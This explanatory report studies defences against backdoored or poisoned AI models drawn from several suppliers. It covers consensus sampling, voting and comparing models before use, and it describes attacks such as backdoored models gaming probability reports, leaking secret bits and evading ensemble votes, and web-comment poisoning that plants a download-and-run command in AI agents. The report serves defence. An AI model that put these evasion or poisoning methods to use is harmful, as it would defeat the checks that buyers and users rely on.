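Consensus sampling needs the probability that each model gives to each draft, and many commercial services do not provide it. Narang and colleagues found that an older OpenAI interface returned the probabilities of only the five most likely next tokens, and the service for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, returned up to 20. If a draft contains a token outside the list, the system cannot calculate the draft's probability.

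The theorem also assumes that each model's reported probabilities match how it really behaves. Suppose the clean models in the example gave $u$ a tiny probability instead of zero, as language models do for almost any text. If the backdoored model ran on its supplier's servers, it could keep drafting $u$ while reporting the same tiny probability. The acceptance ratio for $u$ would then be 1, and the system would return $u$ about 43% of the time, more often than if it picked a model at random. A buyer can make sure the probabilities are accurate by running the models on its own computers.

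Even with honest probabilities, a backdoored model has some influence. Kalai and colleagues show that the system behaves as if the safe models wrote $R$ drafts and the attacker could choose which one to return, or none. Each choice among these $R+1$ options can convey up to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of secret information, or about 2.6 bits when $R$ is 5. At that rate, 26 answers could in principle leak a 20-digit card number. The chance of at least one unsafe answer also grows with the number of requests, so a system that answers millions of requests needs a much lower risk per answer than one that answers a few hundred.

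Finally, the method will probably reject a good answer that only one model is likely to give, such as a brilliant proof that the others would almost never write. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the one outstanding model could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards institute adopted and that later turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

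### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Frequent abstention makes a system less useful, so *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains, called Reliable Consensus Sampling. It begins the same way but records the rejected drafts. If all $R$ attempts fail, it takes the $s$ rejected drafts with the highest acceptance ratios, or all of them if there are fewer than $s$. For each draft, it adds up the $k-s$ largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the draft with the largest total.

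This adds a term to the limit on risk:

$$q(U)\le R\cdot\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\cdot\rho(U)$$

Here $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models, $Z$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the final step returns an unsafe answer. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as $R$ grows. But with long answers and little overlap, $Z$ may be so small that nearly every request reaches the final step. The limit is then roughly $\rho(U)$, which could be close to 1.

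In the example with answers $a$, $b$ and $u$, about 5% of requests reach the final step. If at least four of the five rejected drafts are $u$, at least one of the two drafts that the system compares is $u$, and the system returns $u$ because the backdoored model gave it a probability of 1. This happens in about 1.7% of all requests, whereas ordinary consensus sampling never returns $u$.

In the paper's simulations, the new method returned more answers from safe models than consensus sampling did, but also more from unsafe ones. When fewer than half the models were unsafe, 83% of requests got an answer from a safe model and 17% from an unsafe one. Under consensus sampling, the figures were 20% and 8%, and it abstained on the other 72%. The paper's comparison, which reports a large improvement, counts these abstentions as failures. When the unsafe models worked together, they answered 32% of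 requests under the new method and 16% under consensus sampling. An answer from an unsafe model is not always harmful, but consensus sampling looks safer for a buyer who is worried about backdoors and can tolerate abstention.

The paper also proposes that when someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the system should stop using the model that gave it the highest probability, at least for similar requests. In the simulations, the model identified this way was unsafe about 90% of the time. This could help only if the harm is detectable. For services that do not provide probabilities, the paper suggests that each model could score the drafts instead, but a backdoored model could give its own payload a misleading score.

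### Combining models one token at a time

Another way to avoid abstention is to combine the models at each token instead of judging whole answers. An early method, *CleanGen* (2024), has a suspect model write the text while a second model checks it. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the second model does, the second model chooses a replacement. The second model must already be known to be clean, but a buyer facing undetectable backdoors has no such model.

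Narang and colleagues tested several rules that do not require one. The simplest gives each possible next token the smallest probability that any model gives it, then scales the results up so that they add to 1. A "quorum" rule uses the third-largest of four probabilities instead, so that a low probability from one model cannot exclude a token. A third rule starts from the base model's probabilities and changes them only where training has moved all the models' probabilities in the same direction.

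The table shows how many of 80 medical answers were bad as more of the four models learned from harmful advice. Consensus sampling with $s=1$ gave no bad answers, but it answered at most two questions in each case.

| Rule | One harmful model | Two harmful models | Three harmful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest probability | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Third-largest probability | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Changes from the base model | 3 | 4 | 3 |

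The third rule did well even when most of the models were harmful, because it falls back on the base model whenever the models disagree. But all the models must share that base model, and a backdoor in it could pass to every one of them. The harmful models in the test gave bad advice on ordinary questions and had no secret trigger, and Narang and colleagues did not test attackers who knew the rule.

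Such an attacker could easily defeat the smallest-probability rule. Suppose a clean model gives the payload's next token a probability of 0.1%, and a backdoored model gives it 100%. The smallest probability is 0.1% for that token and zero for every other token. After scaling, that token has a probability of 100%, and the same can happen at every later token. Consensus sampling avoids this because it abstains when the models agree little, instead of scaling up their small overlap. The quorum rule also resists a single attacker, because the other three models still support ordinary tokens.

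An organisation that trains its own models can get a guarantee for generated text by extending the method of splitting the training data among many models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the usual guarantee for labels does not carry over directly. If poisoned data changes one token, every later token depends on different text. Many changes are also harmless, such as starting an answer with "To" instead of "You". Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculate how much poisoned data it would take to produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

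Suppose 30 of 50 models vote for "You", 15 for "To" and 5 for a harmful token, and each poisoned example can change one model's vote. An attacker would need eight poisoned examples to make "To" win, but 13 to make the harmful token win. Ghitu and Wicker used this approach to certify the commands an AI agent sends to other software, with up to 0.5% of the training data poisoned. The success rate of real backdoor attacks fell from 40–48% to below 6% in their tests. Running many models for every token is slow, and the guarantee covers only poisoned training data, as with classifiers.

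All these methods are harder to use with models from different suppliers, because these models often divide text into different tokens. Models can avoid this problem by taking turns to write parts of one answer, as in *The Consensus Trap* (2026). Taking turns improved accuracy when instructions from an attacker had corrupted most of the models, because the clean models could contribute reasoning before the group settled on an answer. But the tests used tasks with checkable answers. In a long program, taking turns would let a backdoored model write part of the code.

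### Voting on decisions and on what programs do

Many systems can avoid these difficulties by asking models for less text. A bank considering a loan can ask each of three models for one of three decisions, such as "approve", "reject" or "refer to staff", take a vote and put the result into a standard letter. An AI agent that makes payments can compare only the payee, amount and date that each model proposes. The possible answers are then few enough for clean models to agree often, and the system can use the same voting rules as a classifier. It should discard any explanation that a model adds, since the explanation could contain a hidden payload.

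Programs can be compared by what they do when run, even if they are written differently. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) runs all the candidate programs on the same test inputs and picks the one whose outputs agree most with the others'. This method doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, and a language model can write the inputs. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) applies a similar idea to programs from different models. It combines a measure of code similarity with a tool that searches for inputs on which two programs give different outputs. It does not weight the programs by each model's confidence, because different models' probabilities are not on a common scale.

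The choice of test inputs can matter more than the voting rule. In *Semantic Voting* (2026), a model described different kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list of negative numbers, and then produced examples of each. Across 18 combinations of Gemini models, settings and benchmarks, this improved accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points over random inputs or the examples supplied with the task. With good inputs, three ways of choosing the winner did about equally well.

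These methods are good at removing ordinary bugs, but a backdoored model could write a program that passes every test and misbehaves only when the program's input contains a trigger. The program would agree with the others during testing and might well win the vote, after which it would run without the other programs to outvote it.

For important software, it is safer to keep several programs written by different models and vote on their outputs every time they run, as in N-version programming. This takes more computing power. The programs must also be unable to do anything except return their outputs, because a vote can't stop a program that has already sent a file to an attacker.

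## Can comparing suppliers' models expose a backdoor before use?

A buyer could compare models from several suppliers before using any of them, and reject a model that behaves suspiciously. Engineers already check computer chips and compilers by comparing independently made versions. Similar methods for machine learning can find many ordinary backdoors, but no efficient comparison can find an undetectable one until the attacker uses it.

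### Comparing circuits from different vendors

Chip designers buy many ready-made circuit blocks, such as adders and decoders, from outside vendors. A vendor can hide a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, inside a block. The Trojan stays inactive until a trigger occurs, such as a counter reaching a certain value or a signal arriving at an antenna. The buyer usually has no trusted copy of the block to compare it with.

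*High-level synthesis for security and trust* (Rajendran, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) proposed using circuit blocks from several vendors to detect the wrong results that Trojans produce. *TL-HLS* (Sengupta, Bhadauria and Mohanty, 2017) developed a more efficient version. The chip performs each operation twice, using blocks from two different vendors, and compares the results. Two blocks from one vendor would be enough to catch a random fault, but both might contain the same Trojan. The method does not detect Trojans that leak data without changing any result.

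Rajendran and colleagues also restricted which vendor's block could perform which operation, so that blocks from the same vendor could not work together, for example by one sending another the signal that activates its Trojan. An AI system could have the same weakness if one model summarises documents and another from the same supplier makes decisions based on the summaries, because a summary could contain the trigger.

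These comparisons take place while the chip is working. Sengupta and colleagues point out that the Trojan has no effect until someone triggers it, so earlier tests are likely to miss it. *Design comparison to identify malicious hardware in external intellectual property* (2011) instead describes an automatic way to compare two similar circuits before use when the buyer trusts neither.

*Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) outlines the basic technique, which is to feed the same inputs to both circuits and add logic that outputs 1 if any of their results differ. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an input that produces a 1. If none exists, the circuits are equivalent. The output of a circuit with memory also depends on earlier inputs, so the comparison has to cover a sequence of steps. According to Reece (2014), in *Assessing and Detecting Malicious Hardware in Integrated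 Circuits*, the comparison can find differences for every possible input within a window of time. It could therefore miss a Trojan that activates only after that window.

A SAT solver can avoid trying inputs one by one, but some problems are still too hard for it. If one circuit contained a hidden signature checker, finding an input that activates it would require forging a signature.

Comparison before use works best when a tester can easily produce the trigger. In *Temperature-triggered Behavioral IPs HW Trojan Detection Method with FPGAs*, Li and Carrion Schafer looked for a Trojan that activates at a particular temperature. They built three versions of one circuit that heated up at different rates, and compared their outputs as they warmed. All three contained the Trojan, but they reached its trigger temperature of 45°C after 318, 352 and 390 seconds, so their outputs differed for a while.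 A tester can try all of the roughly 165 whole-degree readings a temperature sensor can give, but could never try every possible signature.

### Checking one compiler with another

A compiler turns human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run. A tampered compiler can insert malicious code into the programs it produces, including new copies of itself. The compiler's source code then looks clean, and recompiling it with the tampered compiler does not remove the malicious code. Ken Thompson made this "trusting trust" attack famous in a lecture.

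*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to detect it. In the simplest case, where a compiler was built from its own source code, the check has three steps:

1. Compile that source code with a second, independent compiler. The result is a new program that should behave like the original compiler, although its machine code will usually look different.
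2. Use this new program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the original compiler, bit by bit.

If the source code matches the original compiler, the two files should be identical. The new program from step 1 follows the same instructions as an untampered copy of the compiler, so it should produce the same output in step 2. This requires the compiler to be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Most compilers are, apart from details such as timestamps.

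Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the large, widely used GCC. The second compiler can itself be malicious, as long as its malicious code does not affect the check. An attacker would therefore have to coordinate tampering with both compilers without knowing which second compiler the defender will choose.

Passing the check shows only that the compiler matches its source code. Someone still has to read that code, because it may contain something malicious.

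### Why trained models do not match exactly

Two adders should give the same sum for every pair of numbers, so any difference shows that something is wrong. A compiler's source code similarly determines what the compiler should do, but trained models have no such specification. Two honest suppliers' models will disagree about some blurred road signs and loan applications, so a solver that searched for differences between them would find many that are unrelated to a backdoor.

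Even two models trained on the same data by the same method usually end up with different weights. Training typically starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, and parallel processors can round numbers differently each time. Researchers who compare models therefore have to decide how much difference is normal.

Nobody can read a model's training data the way a programmer reads source code. Even if a buyer could prove that a model came from a particular dataset and method, the dataset might still contain poisoned examples.

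### Searching for a trigger that separates two models

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, consider a customer who asks two providers to train a model for the same task. The customer searches for a trigger that affects one model much more than the other. For images, the search adjusts a mask $m$, which controls where an image $x$ changes, and a pattern $p$, which replaces the masked part:

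$$x'=m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The search uses about 1,000 clean examples to find a small change that pushes a model towards one output and makes the two models' internal activity as different as possible.

The result may be an adversarial input that would also fool a clean model. To check, the customer trains both models a little more on clean data, using a tenth of the original dataset. Such training tends to weaken a backdoor, so if it reduces the trigger's success rate by more than 20 percentage points, the customer treats the model as backdoored.

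On a standard set of small photographs, the researchers tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each of three attacks, and reported detecting every backdoored model with no false alarms. For LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, detection rates were 90% to 95% and false alarm rates were 0% to 10%. In a separate comparison, false alarm rates were 10% to 30% without the extra training and zero with it. The paper's text also says that the method detected every backdoor across six model designs, but its results show detection rates of 80% to 90% for three of them.

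These samples are small. Finding no false alarms among 20 clean models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. If backdoors are rare, even a 5% rate would make most alarms false. For example, if one model in 100 has a backdoor and the method detects 95% of those, only about 16% of flagged models would be backdoored.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the providers do not know how the customer will test the models. This assumption excludes attackers who adapt to the method, so it does not make the method robust against them, as Wang and colleagues say it does. If both providers planted the same backdoor, the models would probably react to the trigger in similar ways, and comparing them would reveal little.

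### Repeating parts of the training

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) compares the training itself. The customer supplies the data, the model's design, the training method and the starting weights. One provider does all the training in short segments and returns the weights after each. For some segments, the customer gives several other providers the same starting point and asks them to repeat the segment.

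The customer then measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves by hiding parts of some images and recording how each model's answers change. Honest providers should return similar models, so the distances between them form a tight cluster. If a provider is also teaching its model a backdoor, that model's distances from the others should fall outside the cluster.

In the main tests, eight of 16 providers were malicious and each used a different backdoor. Over 15 runs with different settings, the method caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, for an accuracy of 99.6%. The method also correctly classified five providers training a language model to sort news articles. The distance measure works only for classifiers, so a buyer could not use it for a model that writes text.

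Jia and colleagues tested the method against attackers who knew about it. Attackers who trained their backdoors more gently could evade a direct comparison of weights, but not the comparison of behaviour. Attackers who trained their models to imitate a clean one on the images used for the comparison also failed.

The method assumes that providers do not collude. It still worked in a test where five of the 15 returned models contained the same backdoor, because most were clean. It could make many mistakes if there were at least as many models with the same backdoor as clean ones.

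It can also be expensive. The main statistical test needs about six honest providers, so a customer who expects half to be malicious would need 12. In the experiment on small photographs, training had 45 segments. Repeating five of them at 11 extra providers would more than double the cost, but if an attacker tampered with just one segment, there would be only an 11% chance that the five included it. An attacker may have to tamper with more than one, however, because later training may erase a backdoor that is not reinforced.

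A clean result applies only to the segments that the customer repeats. When the starting model already contained a backdoor, the method correctly did not flag providers who trained it honestly, but this means that a backdoor in a shared base model could pass through every provider unnoticed. A backdoor in the customer's own dataset could pass through in the same way.

### Mystery shopping

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) propose that a consumer protection authority pose as an ordinary customer. The authority would ask a provider to train a model on a known dataset by a known method, then compare the result with models the authority had trained on its own trusted computers. This comparison does not require a second provider.

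The researchers looked for backdoors triggered by a natural kind of image that does not belong to the task. For example, a provider might add pictures of fruit and vegetables labelled "horse" to the training data. The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 with various backdoors of this kind. It measures how far each is from the clean models and sets the threshold that best separates the two groups. A provider's model fails if its typical distance from the clean models is above the threshold.

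The best settings correctly classified all 28 models on a set of small photographs when the authority requested adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes designed to fool it. With ordinary training, they classified 26 correctly. On a face recognition task, the best result was 24 of 28 models classified correctly.

Detection was harder when some attackers knew about the method. These attackers trained a clean model, then trained the backdoored one to imitate it on ordinary images. With a reference set of 180 models, the best version of the method correctly classified 43 of the 50 models in a mixed test.

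Building the reference models costs about 100 times as much as training one model, but the authority can reuse them while the test remains secret. A provider that recognises the test can behave honestly during it and cheat other customers. Berta and colleagues note that a provider could fail because it trained carelessly or cut the training short to save money. A provider that fails therefore probably did not follow instructions, but the failure does not prove that it planted a backdoor.

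The three methods need different kinds of access.

| | Wang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Berta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two providers' finished models | Several providers' work on the same segment | One provider's model and trusted reference models |
| Data and training method | Customer supplies both | Customer supplies both, and the starting weights | Authority knows both |
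| Access to the model | Internal activity and further training | Weights after each segment | Full access for the strongest version |
| Assumption about providers | Independent and unaware of the test | No collusion, and enough honest providers | Unaware of the test |

A company that licenses finished models from independent suppliers will rarely have this access. The suppliers choose their own data and methods, and many let customers use a model only through an online service. Their clean models also differ in many harmless ways, which makes a difference caused by a backdoor harder to notice. Choosing very different suppliers may therefore strengthen a vote among their models but make comparing the models before use less informative.

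### Why comparison cannot find an undetectable backdoor

All three experiments used backdoors that measurably changed the model's behaviour or internal activity. The signature backdoor is a counterexample to Jia and colleagues' claim that every backdoor does this by definition. On any input without a valid signature, the model gives exactly the same answer as it would without the backdoor.

The definition of black-box undetectability rules out a successful comparison for any such backdoor. Suppose a buyer had an efficient procedure $C$ that sends queries to two models and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Someone who wanted to test a single unknown model could then do the following:

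1. Obtain an honestly trained reference model, $H$, for example by training one.
2. Run $C$ on the unknown model and $H$.
3. Report a backdoor if $C$ outputs 1.

These steps form an efficient test of one model using only queries. Undetectability means that no such test can tell a clean model from a backdoored one, so the difference

$$\left|\Pr[C(\text{backdoored},H)=1]-\Pr[C(\text{clean},H)=1]\right|$$

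must be negligible. If $C$ raises a false alarm for 5% of clean models, it will also flag about 5% of backdoored ones. A buyer can make it flag more backdoored models only by accepting equally many false alarms.

Adding suppliers does not help. If several models contain separate backdoors, we can imagine replacing them with clean models one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of an alarm by a negligible amount, and because there are only a few replacements, the total change is also negligible.

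When several models share a backdoor, they are no longer independent, so the argument changes slightly. With the signature backdoor, a tester would still have to forge a signature, however many models check for one. With the random-feature backdoor, two models built around the same secret vector $k$ give the tester more weights to examine, but the cryptographic assumption already covers any polynomial number of weight vectors built around one secret.

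These arguments apply to buyers who can only query the models. White-box undetectability also rules out any efficient test that uses the weights, including one that compares two models' internal activity or trains them further. However, the proven constructions do not show that someone could hide such a backdoor in the networks used in these experiments.

Repeated training can give the tester control over the random numbers, which even the white-box definition does not. The random-feature backdoor depends on the attacker choosing the random weights. The attacker cannot do this if the customer supplies the weights, as in the method of Jia and colleagues, and the customer's own random-number generator has not been compromised. Nobody has tested the method against a cryptographic backdoor. Small rounding differences between computers would also prevent an exact check, and Berta and colleagues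 warn that a dishonest provider could exploit such leeway.

Comparing models before use is still useful because it can catch many ordinary backdoors, which take less skill and access to plant than cryptographic ones. But a clean result is not evidence that a model has no undetectable backdoor.

### Why comparison during use is different

Before use, the tester has to choose inputs without the attacker's key. During use, the attacker creates a triggered input with the key and sends it to the system. Undetectability is defined for a tester who has no such input, so it does not prevent a comparison from working during use, as long as the models do not all share the backdoor.

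The system must compare the models' answers before it acts on them. An attacker may need to use the backdoor only once, so a lender that reviews disagreements weekly, for example, could discover a fraudulent loan after it has paid out the money.

### What a disagreement tells the operator

When two models disagree, the operator cannot tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong or why. Even with a third model, the one that is outvoted may be right. The cause of the disagreement could be an ordinary mistake, an adversarial input or a backdoor.

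Ordinary mistakes will usually be far more common than attacks. Suppose a bank uses two models to assess 10,000 loan applications a month, and each makes independent mistakes on 5% of them. The models will disagree on about 950 ordinary applications. If an attacker submits one triggered application that month, only about one disagreement in 950 will come from the attack. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all the disagreements would take about 240 hours.

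Models that make similar mistakes cause fewer false alarms. In one test of AI judges, the errors of leading models from different suppliers had an average correlation of 0.42. At that level, the two models would disagree on roughly 550 applications. The bank would save staff time but miss more of the models' shared mistakes.

The bank can stop the attack without identifying its cause by having staff decide every disputed application on its merits, so that the trigger has no effect on the decision. But staff who have seen hundreds of harmless disagreements may begin to approve disputed applications without checking them properly.

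An operator who wants to know why suppliers' models disagreed on an input should keep an exact copy of it, because rounding the numbers or compressing an image before storing it could erase a signature hidden in the smallest digits. The operator can then change an insignificant digit and run the models again. This would usually invalidate a simple signature, and the backdoored model would return to its normal answer. The result is only a clue, because an ordinary borderline case might also change and an attacker can design a signature that survives small changes.

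The random-feature backdoor could leave stronger evidence. If the bank can recover the applicant's original figures, for example from tax records, it can work out $k$ and add it to other applications. If the model's decision changes almost every time, the bank has found a working trigger.

A signature backdoor does not allow this, because one triggered input does not show anyone how to make another. But the bank can still run the saved input through any replacement model it is considering. If the new model also gives the suspicious answer, the two may share a backdoor, or they may be making the same mistake.

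## Can one poisoned data source reach every supplier?

Independent suppliers can train their models on the same web pages, so text that an attacker plants there could reach most of the models in a vote. The risk depends on how much training text the suppliers share and how much poisoned text it takes to create a backdoor that survives each supplier's later training.

### How much training data do suppliers share?

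Most developers of language models build on the Common Crawl, an archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit organisation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added every month. Developers can also use datasets that others have filtered from it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three large open datasets. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists three more that draw on it: the Pile, RedPajama and Nemotron-CC.

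Commercial suppliers have also used the Common Crawl. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi as models trained on parts of it. These are older models, and their successors may use different data.

Two datasets from the same archive can still differ a lot, because their makers choose different crawls and filters. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) measured the overlap in three languages by combining five to seven public datasets for each and searching for near-duplicates. In Arabic, removing the duplicates cut the total by 41%. About 30% of the remaining text had appeared in at least two datasets, compared with 33% for Turkish and 36% for Hindi. About 3% of the Turkish text, or 5.7 billion tokens, had appeared in all five datasets.

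Overlap also depends on which dataset one starts from. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that 58% of the Tamil text in the C4 dataset is also in CulturaX, but only 7% of the Tamil text in CulturaX is in C4. Poison in a random part of C4's Tamil text would therefore probably also be in CulturaX, but probably not the other way around. Comparable figures for English are harder to find.

Nobody seems to have measured how many suppliers use the same code repositories or instruction sets (collections of requests and good answers for teaching a model to be an assistant). De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that developers usually rely on a few well-known public instruction sets, such as Alpaca, so an attacker can guess which ones they will use. This is plausible for small developers, but the researchers did not measure it, and large suppliers may write or buy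 their own sets. Public code, like public web pages, is available to every supplier.

### What suppliers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began in August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the research group AIAL, reviews the summaries available at the time. Most suppliers named Common Crawl but not the version, so nobody can check which pages they used. None listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the official template calls for them.

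By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks these summaries, listed 80 of them and another 46 models that appeared to need one. Developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, received the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both.

California has a similar law, but the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data only in general terms, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). A buyer who compares two suppliers' disclosures may learn that both used Common Crawl, but not how much of the same text both kept. The buyer therefore can't estimate $\beta$, the fraction of the backdoor risk that comes from a shared route, from these disclosures.

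### How planted text reaches a dataset

Text on a web page becomes training data only if a crawler finds the page, software extracts the text, and filters accept it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an outsider adds to a page, for example in a public comment, gets through all of these steps. They simulated the additions in stored copies of pages, without altering any real website.

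About 3.4% of the pages that Graf and colleagues sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying these rates gives each page an attacker tries about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final dataset with the poison intact. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automation. Online adverts were a poor route because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

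The estimate covers one set of filters. The true figure could be lower, because the simulation doesn't account for websites removing planted comments before a crawler arrives.

### How much poison is enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

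If a backdoor makes three models produce random text, they will not agree with each other, so the system will abstain. An attacker could use such a backdoor to stop the system, but not to choose its output.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a payload that could be the same across several models, a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on FineWeb after poisoning 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, far more documents than Souly and colleagues used. They then trained each model further on clean data, in three stages, to turn it into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands.

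They designed the poison as an outsider would have to, without using knowledge of the developer's model, other data or later training. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything.

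The backdoor survived the clean training. In the largest model, the file-path trigger produced the payload in at least one of 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced it at most 0.06% of the time, and they did about as well as clean models on standard tests.

Backdoors that spread through training text are probably not cryptographic. Kaneko's proof about poisoned labels supports this, and a model is unlikely to learn to check digital signatures from reading web pages. But tests can miss ordinary backdoors too.

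### What these results mean for a vote

Counting success in at least one of 32 tries makes sense when an attacker faces a single model and can keep trying. But to win a two-of-three vote, the attacker needs two models to produce the payload in response to the same request, so the important figure is each model's success rate per try. Hu and colleagues report this rate in their appendix. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, it averaged 50.9% over three training runs, ranging from 37.2% to 61.8%.

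The last column of the table shows how often a vote among three models would return the payload if all three had learned the backdoor equally well and responded independently.

| Model size and trigger | At least once in 32 tries | Per try | Two-of-three vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, file path | 92.7% | 50.9% | 51% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 51.9% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
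| 4 billion, rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In the first case, the vote offers no protection, and requiring all three to agree would still let the payload through 13% of the time. In the last case, voting makes the attack about 19 times less likely to succeed on any one try.

Assuming independence is probably too optimistic for the rare string. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the payload on each try, about 44% would produce it at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The backdoor must work much better on some prompts than others. If all three models were vulnerable on the same tenth of prompts, the vote would return the payload about 0.8% of the time across all prompts. An attacker who knew which prompts those were could succeed on about 8% of tries.

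Models can also learn the same poison to very different degrees. With the file-path trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model differed only in their random settings, but the attack's success rate per try ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%. If those three models responded independently, a majority vote among them would return the payload about 1.8% of the time, because any majority must include at least one of the two weaker models. Models from different suppliers might vary even more.

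Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested a vote among different suppliers' models. The models they tested were also much smaller than leading commercial ones, and it is unclear how size would affect the results. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable and expect this to continue. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean training. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40%, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. But they planted a general preference for one company over another rather than an action set off by a trigger, and their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

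### Does the number or the share of poisoned samples matter?

Mixing the shared text with plenty of other data makes a supplier safer if the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, adding clean data does not help, and the same 250 documents could compromise a supplier with a small dataset or a huge one.

Souly and colleagues found that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. They got the same result when they trained existing models further, both with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German and with one that removed its refusals of harmful requests. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect of their attack depended on the share instead. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of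 5,000 had the same effect as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues do not settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. All the datasets were the same size, so the number and the share fell together. When the researchers cut the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005%, the rare string worked at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20%. They also trained only one model at each level, and the attack worked slightly better at 0.0005% than at 0.01%.

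The disagreement may arise because the attacks planted different kinds of behaviour. Souly and colleagues used triggers that hardly ever occur in clean text, so more clean text does little to teach the model a different response to them. In their comparison of number and share, Draganov and colleagues planted a general preference with no trigger, which clean examples could weaken. If this explanation is right, a buyer worried about backdoors should pay more attention to the number of poisoned examples than to their share. Extra clean training after the poison can still help, since Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

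### Text written by other models

Suppliers also train on text from other companies' models, so one compromised model could affect several suppliers. Filtering may not prevent this. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait. For example, training a second model on strings of numbers from a model that prefers owls can give it the same preference.

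At first, hidden traits seemed to spread through training data mainly between models with the same base model. When Qwen trained on data from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. This suggested that two suppliers with different base models would be fairly safe from each other's hidden traits.

Draganov and colleagues found a version that works across models from different suppliers. They had Google's Gemma-3 give short answers to ordinary requests while favouring a subject such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and removed answers that seemed to refer to the subject. They then trained other companies' models on the remaining answers and asked those models to name their favourites.

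| Model trained on the answers | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The GPT-4.1 figures come from a test in which the researchers first removed a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean answers almost never named either subject.

If the three models answered independently, a majority would name Reagan 93% of the time, compared with an average of 83% for a single model. A majority would name Catholicism 32% of the time, compared with an average of 39%. Voting strengthens a shared preference once most of the models have it, just as it makes N-version programs less reliable on an input that most of them get wrong.

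Filtering the data made little difference. A language model told exactly how the attack worked and which subject it favoured flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. When another model rewrote every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time.

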